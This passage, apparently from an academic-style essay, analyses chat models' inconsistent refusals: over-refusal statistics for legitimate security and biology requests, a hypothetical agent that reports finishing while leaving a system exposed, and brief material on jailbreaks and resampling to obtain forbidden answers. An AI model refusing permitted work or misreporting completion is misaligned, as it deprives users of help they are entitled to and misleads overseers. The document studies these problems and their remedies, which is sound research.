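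There is good evidence that unstable decisions cluster where people disagree or rules are hard to apply, as with Larsen's copyright requests and the statements that divided human labellers in the study by Gomez and colleagues. But the toxicity classifiers in that study also gave conflicting results on statements that the labellers had judged unanimously. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which larger chat models refused a request for code that used Rust's "unsafe" feature, a standard part of that programming language, while smaller versions answered it. No sensible policy forbids such code, and the larger models may have reacted to the word "unsafe". A model learns the boundary between answering and refusing from examples, so that boundary can fall in places where the written rule is clear.

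Each explanation is therefore probably right for some requests, but their relative importance is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need labels from many people for each request and repeated decisions on the same requests from nearly equivalent models. Gomez and colleagues did this for toxicity filters, but there seems to be no comparable study of refusals by chat models.

Even a low flip rate on clear requests could matter, because most requests are clear. Suppose people disagree about 10% of requests, and 30% of those flip, compared with 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, 30 contested ones and 18 clear ones would flip. Contested requests would be 15 times as likely to flip, but clear ones would still account for 37.5% of all flips. Rewriting the rules for contested cases would not prevent the flips on clear requests.

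## Whether arbitrary refusals are unfair

Suppose two hospitals find the same malicious program on their servers. Their security analysts, Ana and Ben, give the same code to the same chatbot and ask how the program restarts itself after a reboot. The chatbot answers Ana and refuses Ben. The developer's policy allows the question, and nothing about Ben explains the difference. The chatbot refuses this request one time in five, and Ben was unlucky. The chance that it refuses exactly one of them is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

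Ben's case is invented but realistic. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, reports that refusals varied between providers and between runs. Ben has clearly lost something, but writers on arbitrary decisions disagree about whether anyone has wronged him. Most of them had job applications, loans or deleted posts in mind.

### The judge who flips coins

Gomez and colleagues object to the randomness itself. They compare a content filter whose decisions depend on its training seed to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. They apply Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information" and allows only restrictions that are necessary and provided by law. A coin flip follows no rule, so they consider it a violation even when the decision is legally correct. On this view,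 Ben could object to the procedure even if the policy had forbidden his question. They add that no one can tell that a decision was arbitrary without comparing several models.

Only part of this argument applies to chatbots. The treaty binds states, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that it affects companies only indirectly, through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. They also wrote about platforms that remove a user's own speech, whereas Ben's chatbot declined to generate text. The right that best fits his case is the right to seek information, and he can still look elsewhere, unlike someone who has lost a court case.

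The argument is stronger when a state requires the restriction. In 2022 Brazil's electoral court ordered the removal of content "similar" to content it had already banned. During election periods, companies had one to three hours to comply or faced heavy fines. A company that used an unstable filter to meet such a deadline would enforce the law partly by chance.

How easily Ben can detect that a refusal was arbitrary depends on its source. He can discover random sampling by asking twice, but that won't reveal a refusal caused by an accident of the model's pretraining run. Ana would get the second kind of refusal too, so the two analysts would be treated equally, but neither would be given a reason for it.

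### Whether anyone owes Ben consistency

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision does not wrong the person it affects. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they settle on using it for decisions that serve the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender who turns away reliable borrowers loses money, but the borrowers have no right to demand that she pursue profit efficiently. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants to help security analysts but refuses Ben serves its own aim badly, which is unfortunate for him but not unjust.

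This definition is narrow. *Allocation Multiplicity* points out that under it, no model in a Rashomon set can be arbitrary, because each serves the decision-maker's aims about as well as the others. The authors still think relying on a single model may be unfair for other reasons.

One objection to arbitrary refusals is that like cases should be treated alike. Creel and Hellman reply that, on one reading, this principle requires a decision-maker to apply a rule consistently, which they expect algorithms to do because the same input gives the same output. This holds for a credit model, but a chatbot that samples its words can give different outputs for the same input. They also say that a randomised algorithm is still reproducible at a higher level of abstraction, and Ana and Ben did face the same one-in-five chance of refusal. But Creel and Hellman defend lotteries that somebody adopted for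 a reason, such as a belief that chance is the fairest way to share out jobs. Developers sample words to make text varied, and the lottery over refusals is a side effect.

The principle could also mean that people who are alike for the purposes of the rule should get the same result. Creel and Hellman reply that a tool that fails to do this is just worse at its task, and that people are only ever alike relative to some purpose. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which requests are alike. A developer using it would judge a request by its technical content, weighing what it adds to an attack against what it does for defence and how often legitimate users need it, and would give no weight to the user's stated intent. The analysts' requests have identical content,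 so a developer that adopted this framework could not claim that the two cases differ.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions for promises and reliance. An employer who advertises certain qualifications may owe it to applicants to judge them by those qualifications. They are unsure how far reliance goes, since an employer may realise during the interviews that she misunderstood what the job requires. Ben's claim seems stronger than the applicants'. If he pays for the service and the published policy allows his question, the developer has invited him to rely on that policy, and its answer to Ana shows that it has not changed its mind. His complaint would then be about a broken commitment, so he would have the same complaint even if the model refused everyone.

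### When every model refuses

Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem starts when many decision-makers exclude the same person. A job applicant whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to the next, but applying elsewhere doesn't help if every employer uses the same software. The exclusion is more serious when it closes more options or more important ones.

Rival products can make the same mistakes even if the companies share no software, because the companies often train on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite medical algorithms, whose training data come disproportionately from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. They tested whether building on a shared model causes it and got mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers adapted the model.

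Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the worry is mistaken for hiring. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without jobs whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate whom the first employer ranks second can get the next job, because the top candidate is no longer available. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every employer hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work when employers used different algorithms. They set this case aside because it assumes that variety in algorithms creates jobs.

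A chatbot can answer one person without taking anything from another, whereas a job given to one applicant is no longer open to the rest. Suppose that five companies' models each refuse 20% of legitimate requests. If all five refuse the same ones, 20% of legitimate requests get no answer anywhere. If their decisions are independent, the share is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The argument that shared arbitrary decisions are unfair because they exclude the same people everywhere is therefore sounder for refusals than for jobs, although an answer from a chatbot usually matters much less than a job.

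Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found some evidence of both uniform exclusion and excessive variation. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. The study did not cover refusals, which could be more alike if developers adopt similar safety rules.

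Measuring this similarity requires choosing a baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. If every model refuses plainly harmful requests, this excludes hardly anyone with a legitimate purpose. The exclusion argument therefore depends on the share of legitimate requests that every available model refuses.

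A user refused by one model may be able to get help from another model made by the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which language models screened biological sequences for danger. Of 100 harmless sequences, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist refused by Sonnet could have used Haiku instead, if Haiku screened well enough for the purpose.

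Attackers can also try other models. If five independent models each refuse a forbidden request 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance that at least one will answer it. The variety that protects Ben from exclusion therefore also helps people whom every developer wants to refuse.

### Asking again

Ben can also resend his question. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of refusal, the chance of three refusals in a row is 0.8%. The table compares two models that receive legitimate requests from 1,000 people, each asking something different.

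| Model's behaviour | People refused at first | People still refused after three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request one time in five | 200 | 8 |
| Always refuses the same fifth of requests | 200 | 200 |

Both models refuse 20% of the time, but the inconsistent one leaves far fewer people without an answer. Creel and Hellman similarly recommend keeping a set of hiring classifiers that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision, so that no qualified applicant is rejected everywhere. If errors will remain, they think it is better to spread them out. Ganesh and colleagues also consider controlled multiplicity desirable where homogenization is a greater concern than arbitrariness in individual decisions.

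Consistent errors can be easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. Similarly, a developer can reproduce and correct a refusal that happens every time, whereas an occasional one may look like noise. The second model in the table could therefore be fairer in the long run, but only if the developer looks for its mistakes.

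Not everyone is equally able to try again. Hedden and Raghavan observe that when sending more job applications improves the outcome, wealthier people tend to benefit because they can send more, though unemployed people may have more time to apply. With chatbots, knowledge probably matters more than time. Ben benefits from a second attempt only if he knows that a refusal can be bad luck, and a user who assumes the question itself caused the first refusal will give up.

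### Costs to legitimate users

Some of the best evidence about serious refusals comes from cybersecurity. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

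The models refused most often on tasks that are urgent during an attack.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

These figures include vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals. Campbell and colleagues identified all of them by searching for typical phrases. The three models date from 2024.

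Telling the models they were authorised did not seem to help students. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it mainly when a request sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues also removed these statements and resubmitted the requests. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. However, their description suggests that they did this only for requests the models had refused. Some of those would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any change, so random sampling may explain part of the drop.

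The study measures over-refusal, but it also suggests that similar requests often got different results. For each refused request, the researchers found the ten others closest to it in meaning. Only 32.7% of those had also been refused, and the rest had received help. However, similar wording does not make two requests equivalent, and different models may have handled them. The study also does not show how often a model would have made a different decision.

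A student can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent working alone may be unable to do either, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. If an agent had to respond to an incident, analyse the malicious program and secure the system, and the refusal rates in the table applied independently, its chance of completing all three steps without a refusal would be 0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562, or about 30%. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not test agents.

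Not all newer models share this problem. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 20 offensive security challenges, with five attempts at each. Six of the models refused no more than 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. This worried the researchers, because only 18 of the 800 attempts showed the behaviour they wanted. The results show that a developer cannot deal with cases like Ben's simply by making models refuse less, though they do not show that over-refusal of defenders has disappeared, because the tasks were offensive.

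### Lotteries and the choice between equal models

Some philosophers defend deliberate randomness. John Broome holds that when several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, fairness requires giving each an equal chance of getting it. If their claims are unequal, he thinks their chances should be proportional to their claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson used this view in 2024 to argue that machine-learning decisions about scarce resources should involve some randomness. According to *Allocation Multiplicity*, they would use a set of equally good models to find the people whose predictions vary most, and randomise their decisions.

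Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that unequal claims call for a lottery, and suggest that fairness may instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if Broome is right, a lottery can be further from the ideal than a fixed decision. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

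The argument for a lottery fails for refusals because answers are not scarce. The developer can answer both analysts at almost no extra cost. A lottery would make more sense for something limited, such as the time of staff who review disputed refusals.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) used multiplicity differently, noting that when several models are equally accurate, some may be better in other ways. *From Decisions to Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2026) cites them for the idea that developers can select or combine models to minimise harm. Suppose that two models each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests. One mostly refuses requests for advertising slogans, and the other mostly refuses questions from people dealing with a cyberattack. A developer who looked at the individual refusals, not just the error rate, would have good reason to choose the first.

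By choosing which model to release, the developer also chooses which legitimate users get refusals, even if it never checks who they are. This weakens an excuse it might offer Ben, that every model makes mistakes and would refuse some legitimate users. US law already takes a similar view of some decisions about credit, jobs and housing. A company can defend a model with discriminatory effects as necessary for its business, but it may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. According to *Allocation Multiplicity*, some courts have expected companies to make a reasonable search for such an alternative.

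Such a search can fail. In a healthcare example, *Allocation Multiplicity* sampled many equally good models and compared the patients they selected with all the selections that would have been equally useful. The sample missed many of the less discriminatory selections. The search would also be expensive for a chatbot developer, because the largest differences in refusals between otherwise similar models came from separate pretraining runs.

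### What people think of multiplicity

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 US adults about AI decisions in one of eight settings, such as tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades. Participants rated the fairness of a model, learned that an equally good model would decide some cases differently, and rated the first model again. Overall, the ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.703). On individual questions, participants became slightly less confident in the model's decisions and slightly more willing to see it used.

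Participants cared about what should happen when the two models disagreed. Given pairs of possible solutions, they chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random decision in 27.9% of those that included a random decision. They also opposed keeping the first model's decision, though they usually preferred this to a random one. Training a more complex model was more popular. The preference for a human was stronger when the stakes were high.

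These preferences conflict with Creel and Hellman's advice. Meyer and colleagues point out that a fixed model and a random one are much the same for someone who faces a decision only once, since the person cannot predict either. In the table of 1,000 users, for instance, both models refuse 200 people at first. Participants may have been thinking of repeated encounters, or may have felt that a fixed model is easier to hold to account.

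It is uncertain how well the results apply to chatbots. The closest setting was the removal of fake online reviews, and participants were not asked about refusals. The cases were hypothetical, and participants did not learn whether the models disagreed about them personally. Knowing this might have changed their ratings. The solution participants liked most would also be hard to provide on a large scale, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

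One option in the survey was to give people the good outcome whenever the models disagreed. It was more popular for rewards than for punishments. Singh and Castillo propose a version of this for prisoners, assigning each person the lowest risk that any of the equally accurate models predicts. Under this rule, Ben would get an answer whenever any nearly equivalent model would give one. That seems fair for harmless questions, but for dangerous ones the most permissive model would always determine the outcome.

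### Unequal refusals and unequal instability

Arbitrariness could also be unfair if some groups of users experience more of it than others. Experiencing more arbitrariness is different from being refused more often.

| Group | Treatment of its requests | Refusal rate | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model always refuses 10% and always answers the rest | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | The model refuses every request 10% of the time | 10% | 18% |
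| 3 | The model always refuses 30% and always answers the rest | 30% | 0% |

Groups 1 and 2 have the same refusal rate, but only group 2 gets unpredictable decisions. An audit that compares only refusal rates would not detect this difference. Group 3 gets entirely predictable decisions but three times as many refusals.

Which difference is worse depends on the theory. Gomez and colleagues regard unequal instability as discrimination even if it has a clear explanation, because everyone is entitled to a decision based on rules. Creel and Hellman would probably worry more about group 3, whose members cannot get an answer by trying again. Group 2 could still be badly off if its members are less likely than others to know that a second attempt might work.

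No published study appears to have measured whether chat models' refusals are less stable for some groups of users than for others. Gomez and colleagues studied toxicity classifiers, and the differences they found were between the groups that a statement was about. Researchers could test chat models by sending the same requests many times with different signals of who is asking, such as dialect or a stated occupation, and comparing pairwise disagreement across the groups.

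The researchers would have to allow for each group's refusal rate, because it limits how unstable the decisions can be. If a model refuses a share r of a group's requests, two runs can disagree on at most 2r(1 − r) of them on average. That is 18% for a group with a 10% refusal rate and 42% for one with a 30% rate, so the second group could show more instability just because it is refused more often. Comparing each group's disagreement with its own limit would help to separate this effect from other differences in stability.

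## Methods for making refusals more consistent

### Voting and temperature zero

When random sampling causes the disagreement, a company can generate several replies to a request, have a judge model label each one as a refusal or an answer, and send the user a reply from the majority. Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of five replies are refusals is

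10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

When two users' requests each go through such a vote, the users get different decisions 27% of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), compared with 42% for single replies. The table shows how often users get different decisions on other requests.

| Chance that one reply is a refusal | Single replies | Votes of five | Votes of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
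| 60% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting across replies works best on requests where the model's decision was already fairly stable. If the model refuses a request half the time, voting doesn't make the decision more consistent, no matter how many replies it includes.

Five replies take about five times as much computing as one. With an ordinary model, the decision is usually clear from the first few words, so the company could stop the other four replies early. A reasoning model would have to generate much of its reasoning first. The company could also take a vote only when the decision margin is small. If that were true of 5% of requests, the extra computing would fall from 400% to 20%. The saving depends on the traffic. For the small decision model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the margin was below one for 4% of items from familiar kinds of task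 and 59% of items from public test sets.

Voting also makes it harder to get a forbidden answer by asking repeatedly. Larsen estimated that a user would typically need only two attempts to get full compliance, across the 454 combinations of model and harmful request that had produced it at least once. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, a user who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt is decided by a vote of five responses, that chance falls to 4%. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions but did not test it on a live service.

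Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of words and requires no extra computation. Batching can still change the output, and preventing this requires batch-invariant kernels. A model that spreads its refusals over several wordings may also always answer at temperature zero, even though a vote over many sampled replies would almost always produce a refusal.

### Ensembles that can abstain

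Developers can train several models and take a vote among their answers. This reduces the random effects of training, which voting over one model's replies does not remove. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) adds the option to abstain. The method counts the votes for the two most popular answers and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both answers were equally common among all the models the training procedure could produce. If this probability is at most a chosen limit α, the ensemble gives the more popular answer. Otherwise it abstains.

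With α at 5%, the ensemble answers only if at least nine of ten models agree, or fifteen of twenty. Five models are too few, because they would vote unanimously 6.25% of the time even if each model were equally likely to give either answer. For any case, this requirement limits the chance that the ensemble gives an answer other than the one most such models would give to at most α.

Black and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly about credit and medicine. Among single models that differed only in random seed, at least one pair disagreed on 3.7% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. Selective ensembles of ten models never gave conflicting answers. They abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six datasets and on 29.1% in the seventh, which had only 800 examples.

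Those results leave out disagreement over when to abstain. If 90% of possible models would refuse a request, an ensemble of ten has a 74% chance of reaching the nine votes it needs to decide. Two such ensembles would therefore have a 39% chance of disagreeing about whether to abstain.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical image type and network design, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. They combined models into ensembles that gave a diagnosis only when every member agreed. For one design, two single models gave the same diagnosis on 95.9% of abdominal CT images. When an ensemble of ten models gave a diagnosis, a second ensemble gave the same one 97.5% of the time.

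That improvement is larger than it looks, because almost all of the other 2.5% are abstentions by the second ensemble. Even if an image split the models evenly, two unanimous ensembles of ten would contradict each other only about once in 500,000 times. The ensembles therefore replaced nearly all conflicting diagnoses with abstentions, but which patients get an abstention still depends partly on which ten models the hospital happened to train. With breast ultrasound images, abstentions were so common that the measured stability fell for two of the four designs. On chest X-rays, the models sometimes all made the same mistake, which voting cannot detect.

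More accurate models also disagreed less. On eye scans, a larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than a smaller one, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and that share barely changed.

An ensemble of chat models would be expensive. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the large differences came from separate pretraining runs, so a useful ensemble would need several of them. Ten copies with different post-training seeds would be much cheaper, but they would agree on most requests because they share a pretraining run. Ensembles are more practical for separate safety filters, which can be as small as the toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues retrained.

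Developers can also get some of an ensemble's stability from a single model. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes codistillation, in which copies of a model train together and learn partly from each other's predictions. This reduced disagreement between retrained models by 35%, about as much as a two-model ensemble did, without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) describes training a new model partly to imitate the one it replaces, which limits how many decisions change in an update. Neither paper tested refusals, and imitating the old model would also preserve its mistakes.

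### Predicting which decisions would survive retraining

It may be possible to find unstable decisions without training more models. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* proposes making small random changes to the numbers that represent an input inside the model, 30 times in most tests, and checking how much the prediction moves. The score is

local stability = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

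Here x is the original input, the xᵢ are its altered versions, and f is the probability the model gives to its original prediction. If f is 0.9 for the original and every altered version, the score is 0.9. If f is still 0.9 for the original, but half the altered versions get 0.9 and half get 0.5, their average is 0.7 and the average change from the original is 0.2, so the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

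The researchers checked the score against 40 models fine-tuned with different seeds on each of six datasets, such as credit records written out as sentences. In the main comparison, the strength of the correlation between one model's score and the actual pairwise disagreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across datasets, compared with 0.26 to 0.93 for the model's confidence alone. The score did better on five of the six datasets. On one dataset, training a single model and scoring the test cases took 24 minutes, while training and running 100 models took about nine hours.

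The paper also proves that, with k altered versions, an idealised target model gives the same prediction with a probability of at least the score minus ε. This bound holds with a chance of at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32). For 30 versions and an ε of 0.3, the guaranteed chance is only 8%, and raising it to 95% would take more than 1,000 versions. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

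All of these experiments used tabular data with a fixed set of possible answers, whereas a refusal can take many forms. Nobody appears to have tested whether the score predicts which refusals are stable. The retrained models also all started from the same pretrained model, so the results do not show whether the score can predict the effect of a new pretraining run.

### What abstaining could mean for a refusal

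A hospital can pass an uncertain scan to a doctor, but a chatbot that abstains from deciding has in effect refused the user. Abstention therefore helps only if it leads to some other response.

A model can ask a clarifying question when a missing detail would settle whether it should refuse, such as whether the user wants a summary of a song or its full copyrighted lyrics. This is less useful when the decision depends on the user's purpose, because anyone can claim a good one.

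Human review was the most popular solution in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, but a large service could offer it for only a very small share of requests. If reviewers spent two minutes on one in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, OpenAI would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Reviewers would also disagree on borderline requests. A specialised service with fewer users, such as a tool for biologists, could manage human review more easily.

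The chatbot could also give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details. It can do this immediately and without any staff.

### Graded replies

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. An earlier model, o3, had given full technical instructions for setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The new method trains the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives.

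During reinforcement learning, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, general guidance scores 0.6 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.3 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, so the model learns to give general guidance. OpenAI also rewrote its rule on illicit behaviour. The old rule asked whether the user wanted something resembling instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one asks whether the reply would make harm materially easier.

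Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one with the new training and one with traditional refusal training. Human reviewers judged 90% of replies safe from the model with the new training, compared with 87% from the model with refusal training. The reviewers found the new training's reply more helpful for 53% of prompts and the refusal training's reply more helpful for 30%. Unsafe replies also became less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in many other ways.

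None of these figures measures consistency. The researchers generated four replies to each prompt, enough to estimate a rough flip rate, but they reported only averages. Graded replies could even increase the number of flips, because there are now two boundaries between types of reply instead of one. Many of the flips that Larsen recorded were already between a refusal and a partial answer.

The flips should matter less to users, however. OpenAI's helpfulness scale runs from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. If a model gives one or the other with equal probability, two users' replies differ by 1.5 points on average. If it alternates between a refusal with safety advice (2) and a partial answer (3), the average difference is 0.5 points, even though the flip rate is the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the existing boundary between refusing and answering but makes the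 refusals more constructive. That would not reduce flips, but users who get a refusal would still receive something useful.

### Training for consistent answers and clearer rules

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. They then trained the model to respond to the jailbreak version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. This took between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. On one benchmark, the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

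The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers compared this training with a variant that makes the model's internal state, rather than its words, similar for both versions of the request. The table shows averages over two tests of each kind.

| Training method for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 5.7% | 75.5% |
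| Similar internal state | 38.1% | 88.3% |

There were only 191 harmless requests. All of them looked harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would solve the problem, but they did not try it.

This method reduces variation caused by wording, but there seems to be no published test of whether it also reduces flips between seeds. Larsen suggests penalising inconsistent refusals during training. A developer who tried this would need to choose the target reply carefully, because if a model refuses a request 70% of the time, a single sampled reply has a 30% chance of training the model towards the less common decision. Using the majority decision from several models as the target would avoid this and reduce the influence of any one training run.

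A model can also become consistent in a useless way, since a chatbot that refuses everything never flips. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against such solutions by adding a second term to the training objective:

loss = inconsistency + λ × inaccuracy

The weight λ sets how much accuracy counts. With a suitable accuracy term, consistency training can improve both consistency and accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score how well a robot is doing a task. Averaging the scores over several wordings of the task made them more reliable but required several queries each time. Penalising differences between wordings during training improved both with no extra queries.

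Clearer written rules are an easier remedy for requests that are borderline because the policy is vague, although He and colleagues did not test how their reworded rules would affect a model's refusals. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rule it states matches its behaviour. The training can change either the model's refusals or the stated rule, so a match does not mean that either is correct.

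### Consistent mistakes

Most of these methods favour whichever decision was already more common, right or wrong. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a legitimate request 70% of the time. Within three attempts, 66% of users would get an answer if the model generated one reply per attempt, but only 41% would if each attempt used the majority decision from five replies. If the model refuses at temperature zero and the server removes numerical noise, resending the same request always produces another refusal. Voting can also make a model more likely to answer a forbidden request. If it answers 60% of the time with single replies, a vote of five raises that to 68%.

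Consistency training carries the same risk. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, because it assumes the model handles the plain request well. They avoided this by keeping only examples in which the model had refused the plain version. A developer who uses voting could take a similar precaution by checking the majority decision on the most unstable requests against the written policy before making it permanent. People would need to do this checking, but only for a small share of requests.

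### Identical output and stable behaviour

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making identical output the default goal and distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the same request always produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the probability of each outcome stays the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means the reply's meaning and its compliance with safety rules stay the same, even if the wording changes.

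A model can have one kind of consistency without the others. If it refuses a request 70% of the time on every server, its behaviour is distributionally reproducible, but two users making that request will still get different decisions 42% of the time. A model with bitwise determinism could refuse a request every time but answer the same request with a comma added. Semantic stability matters most for users, and a model that always declines a forbidden request has it even if the wording of the refusal varies.

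Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests miss rare but dangerous replies. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a test at temperature zero will probably record a refusal, while a million sampled replies would include about 10,000 that comply. This is a good reason not to test a model at temperature zero and then release it at a higher temperature. The objection is weaker if the released service also runs deterministically, because users would then get the same reply as the testers, at least for the exact requests tested.

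Their other safety argument does apply to a deterministic service. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, it works every time and for everyone. The developer can also reproduce the attack reliably, which makes the flaw easier to fix, but the attacker has the advantage until it is fixed.

Joshi and colleagues also say that determinism harms reasoning, because models often do better when they sample several chains of thought and vote on the answer. A server can avoid this by using the same five seeds for every request, so that it votes across five different chains of thought but reaches the same result each time the user asks. The objection is therefore stronger against relying on a single temperature-zero reply than against making the server's calculations repeatable. Joshi and colleagues still consider bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging, checking whether an update has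 changed a model's behaviour, and some scientific audits.

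## What safety tests and published policies can be held to

A developer's policy and test results may not be enough to predict how the model will treat a request, because the decision can change at each step between those documents and a reply. The developer trains the model to follow the policy and tests it, a company then runs it on its own servers, and the software samples the words.

### From a written policy to one user's answer

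OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why released models do not fully follow the company's policy. Training can lag behind policy changes, can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks the policy, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new cases. Chance in pretraining adds to these problems, since models that Chang and colleagues trained with the same recipe differed in how they treated some prompts.

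A safety test measures one configuration at one time. A developer might test a model at 16-bit precision on a lightly loaded server, while a hosting company runs a 4-bit copy in large batches. The operator's standing instructions, or system prompt, can also affect the result. In the July 2026 report accompanying Opus 5, called a system card, Anthropic said the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A result from either setting could mislead users of the other.

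Models and their instructions also change after release. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recalls that an unauthorised change to a system prompt led xAI's Grok to make antisemitic comments in July 2025. After each change, earlier test results no longer described the product people were using, although neither case was an example of a model changing its answers at random.

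OpenAI says that its Model Spec describes only the model, and that the full product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. If a separate filter blocks a request, the user therefore can't tell from the Model Spec whether the model itself would have answered.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the number of attempts and the exact system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards. To make a refusal test repeatable, a tester would also need to record the temperature, numerical precision and serving software.

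### What a test with no failures can establish

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the test cannot rule out failure rates of up to about 1%. For n independent trials with no failures,

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. At a failure rate of 1%, a service that received a million similar requests would fail 10,000 times.

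The formula assumes that each trial uses a new request, drawn at random from the kind of requests the claim covers. Repeating the same prompt 300 times does not meet this assumption. The table shows what would happen if a model always failed on 2% of prompts and never failed on the rest.

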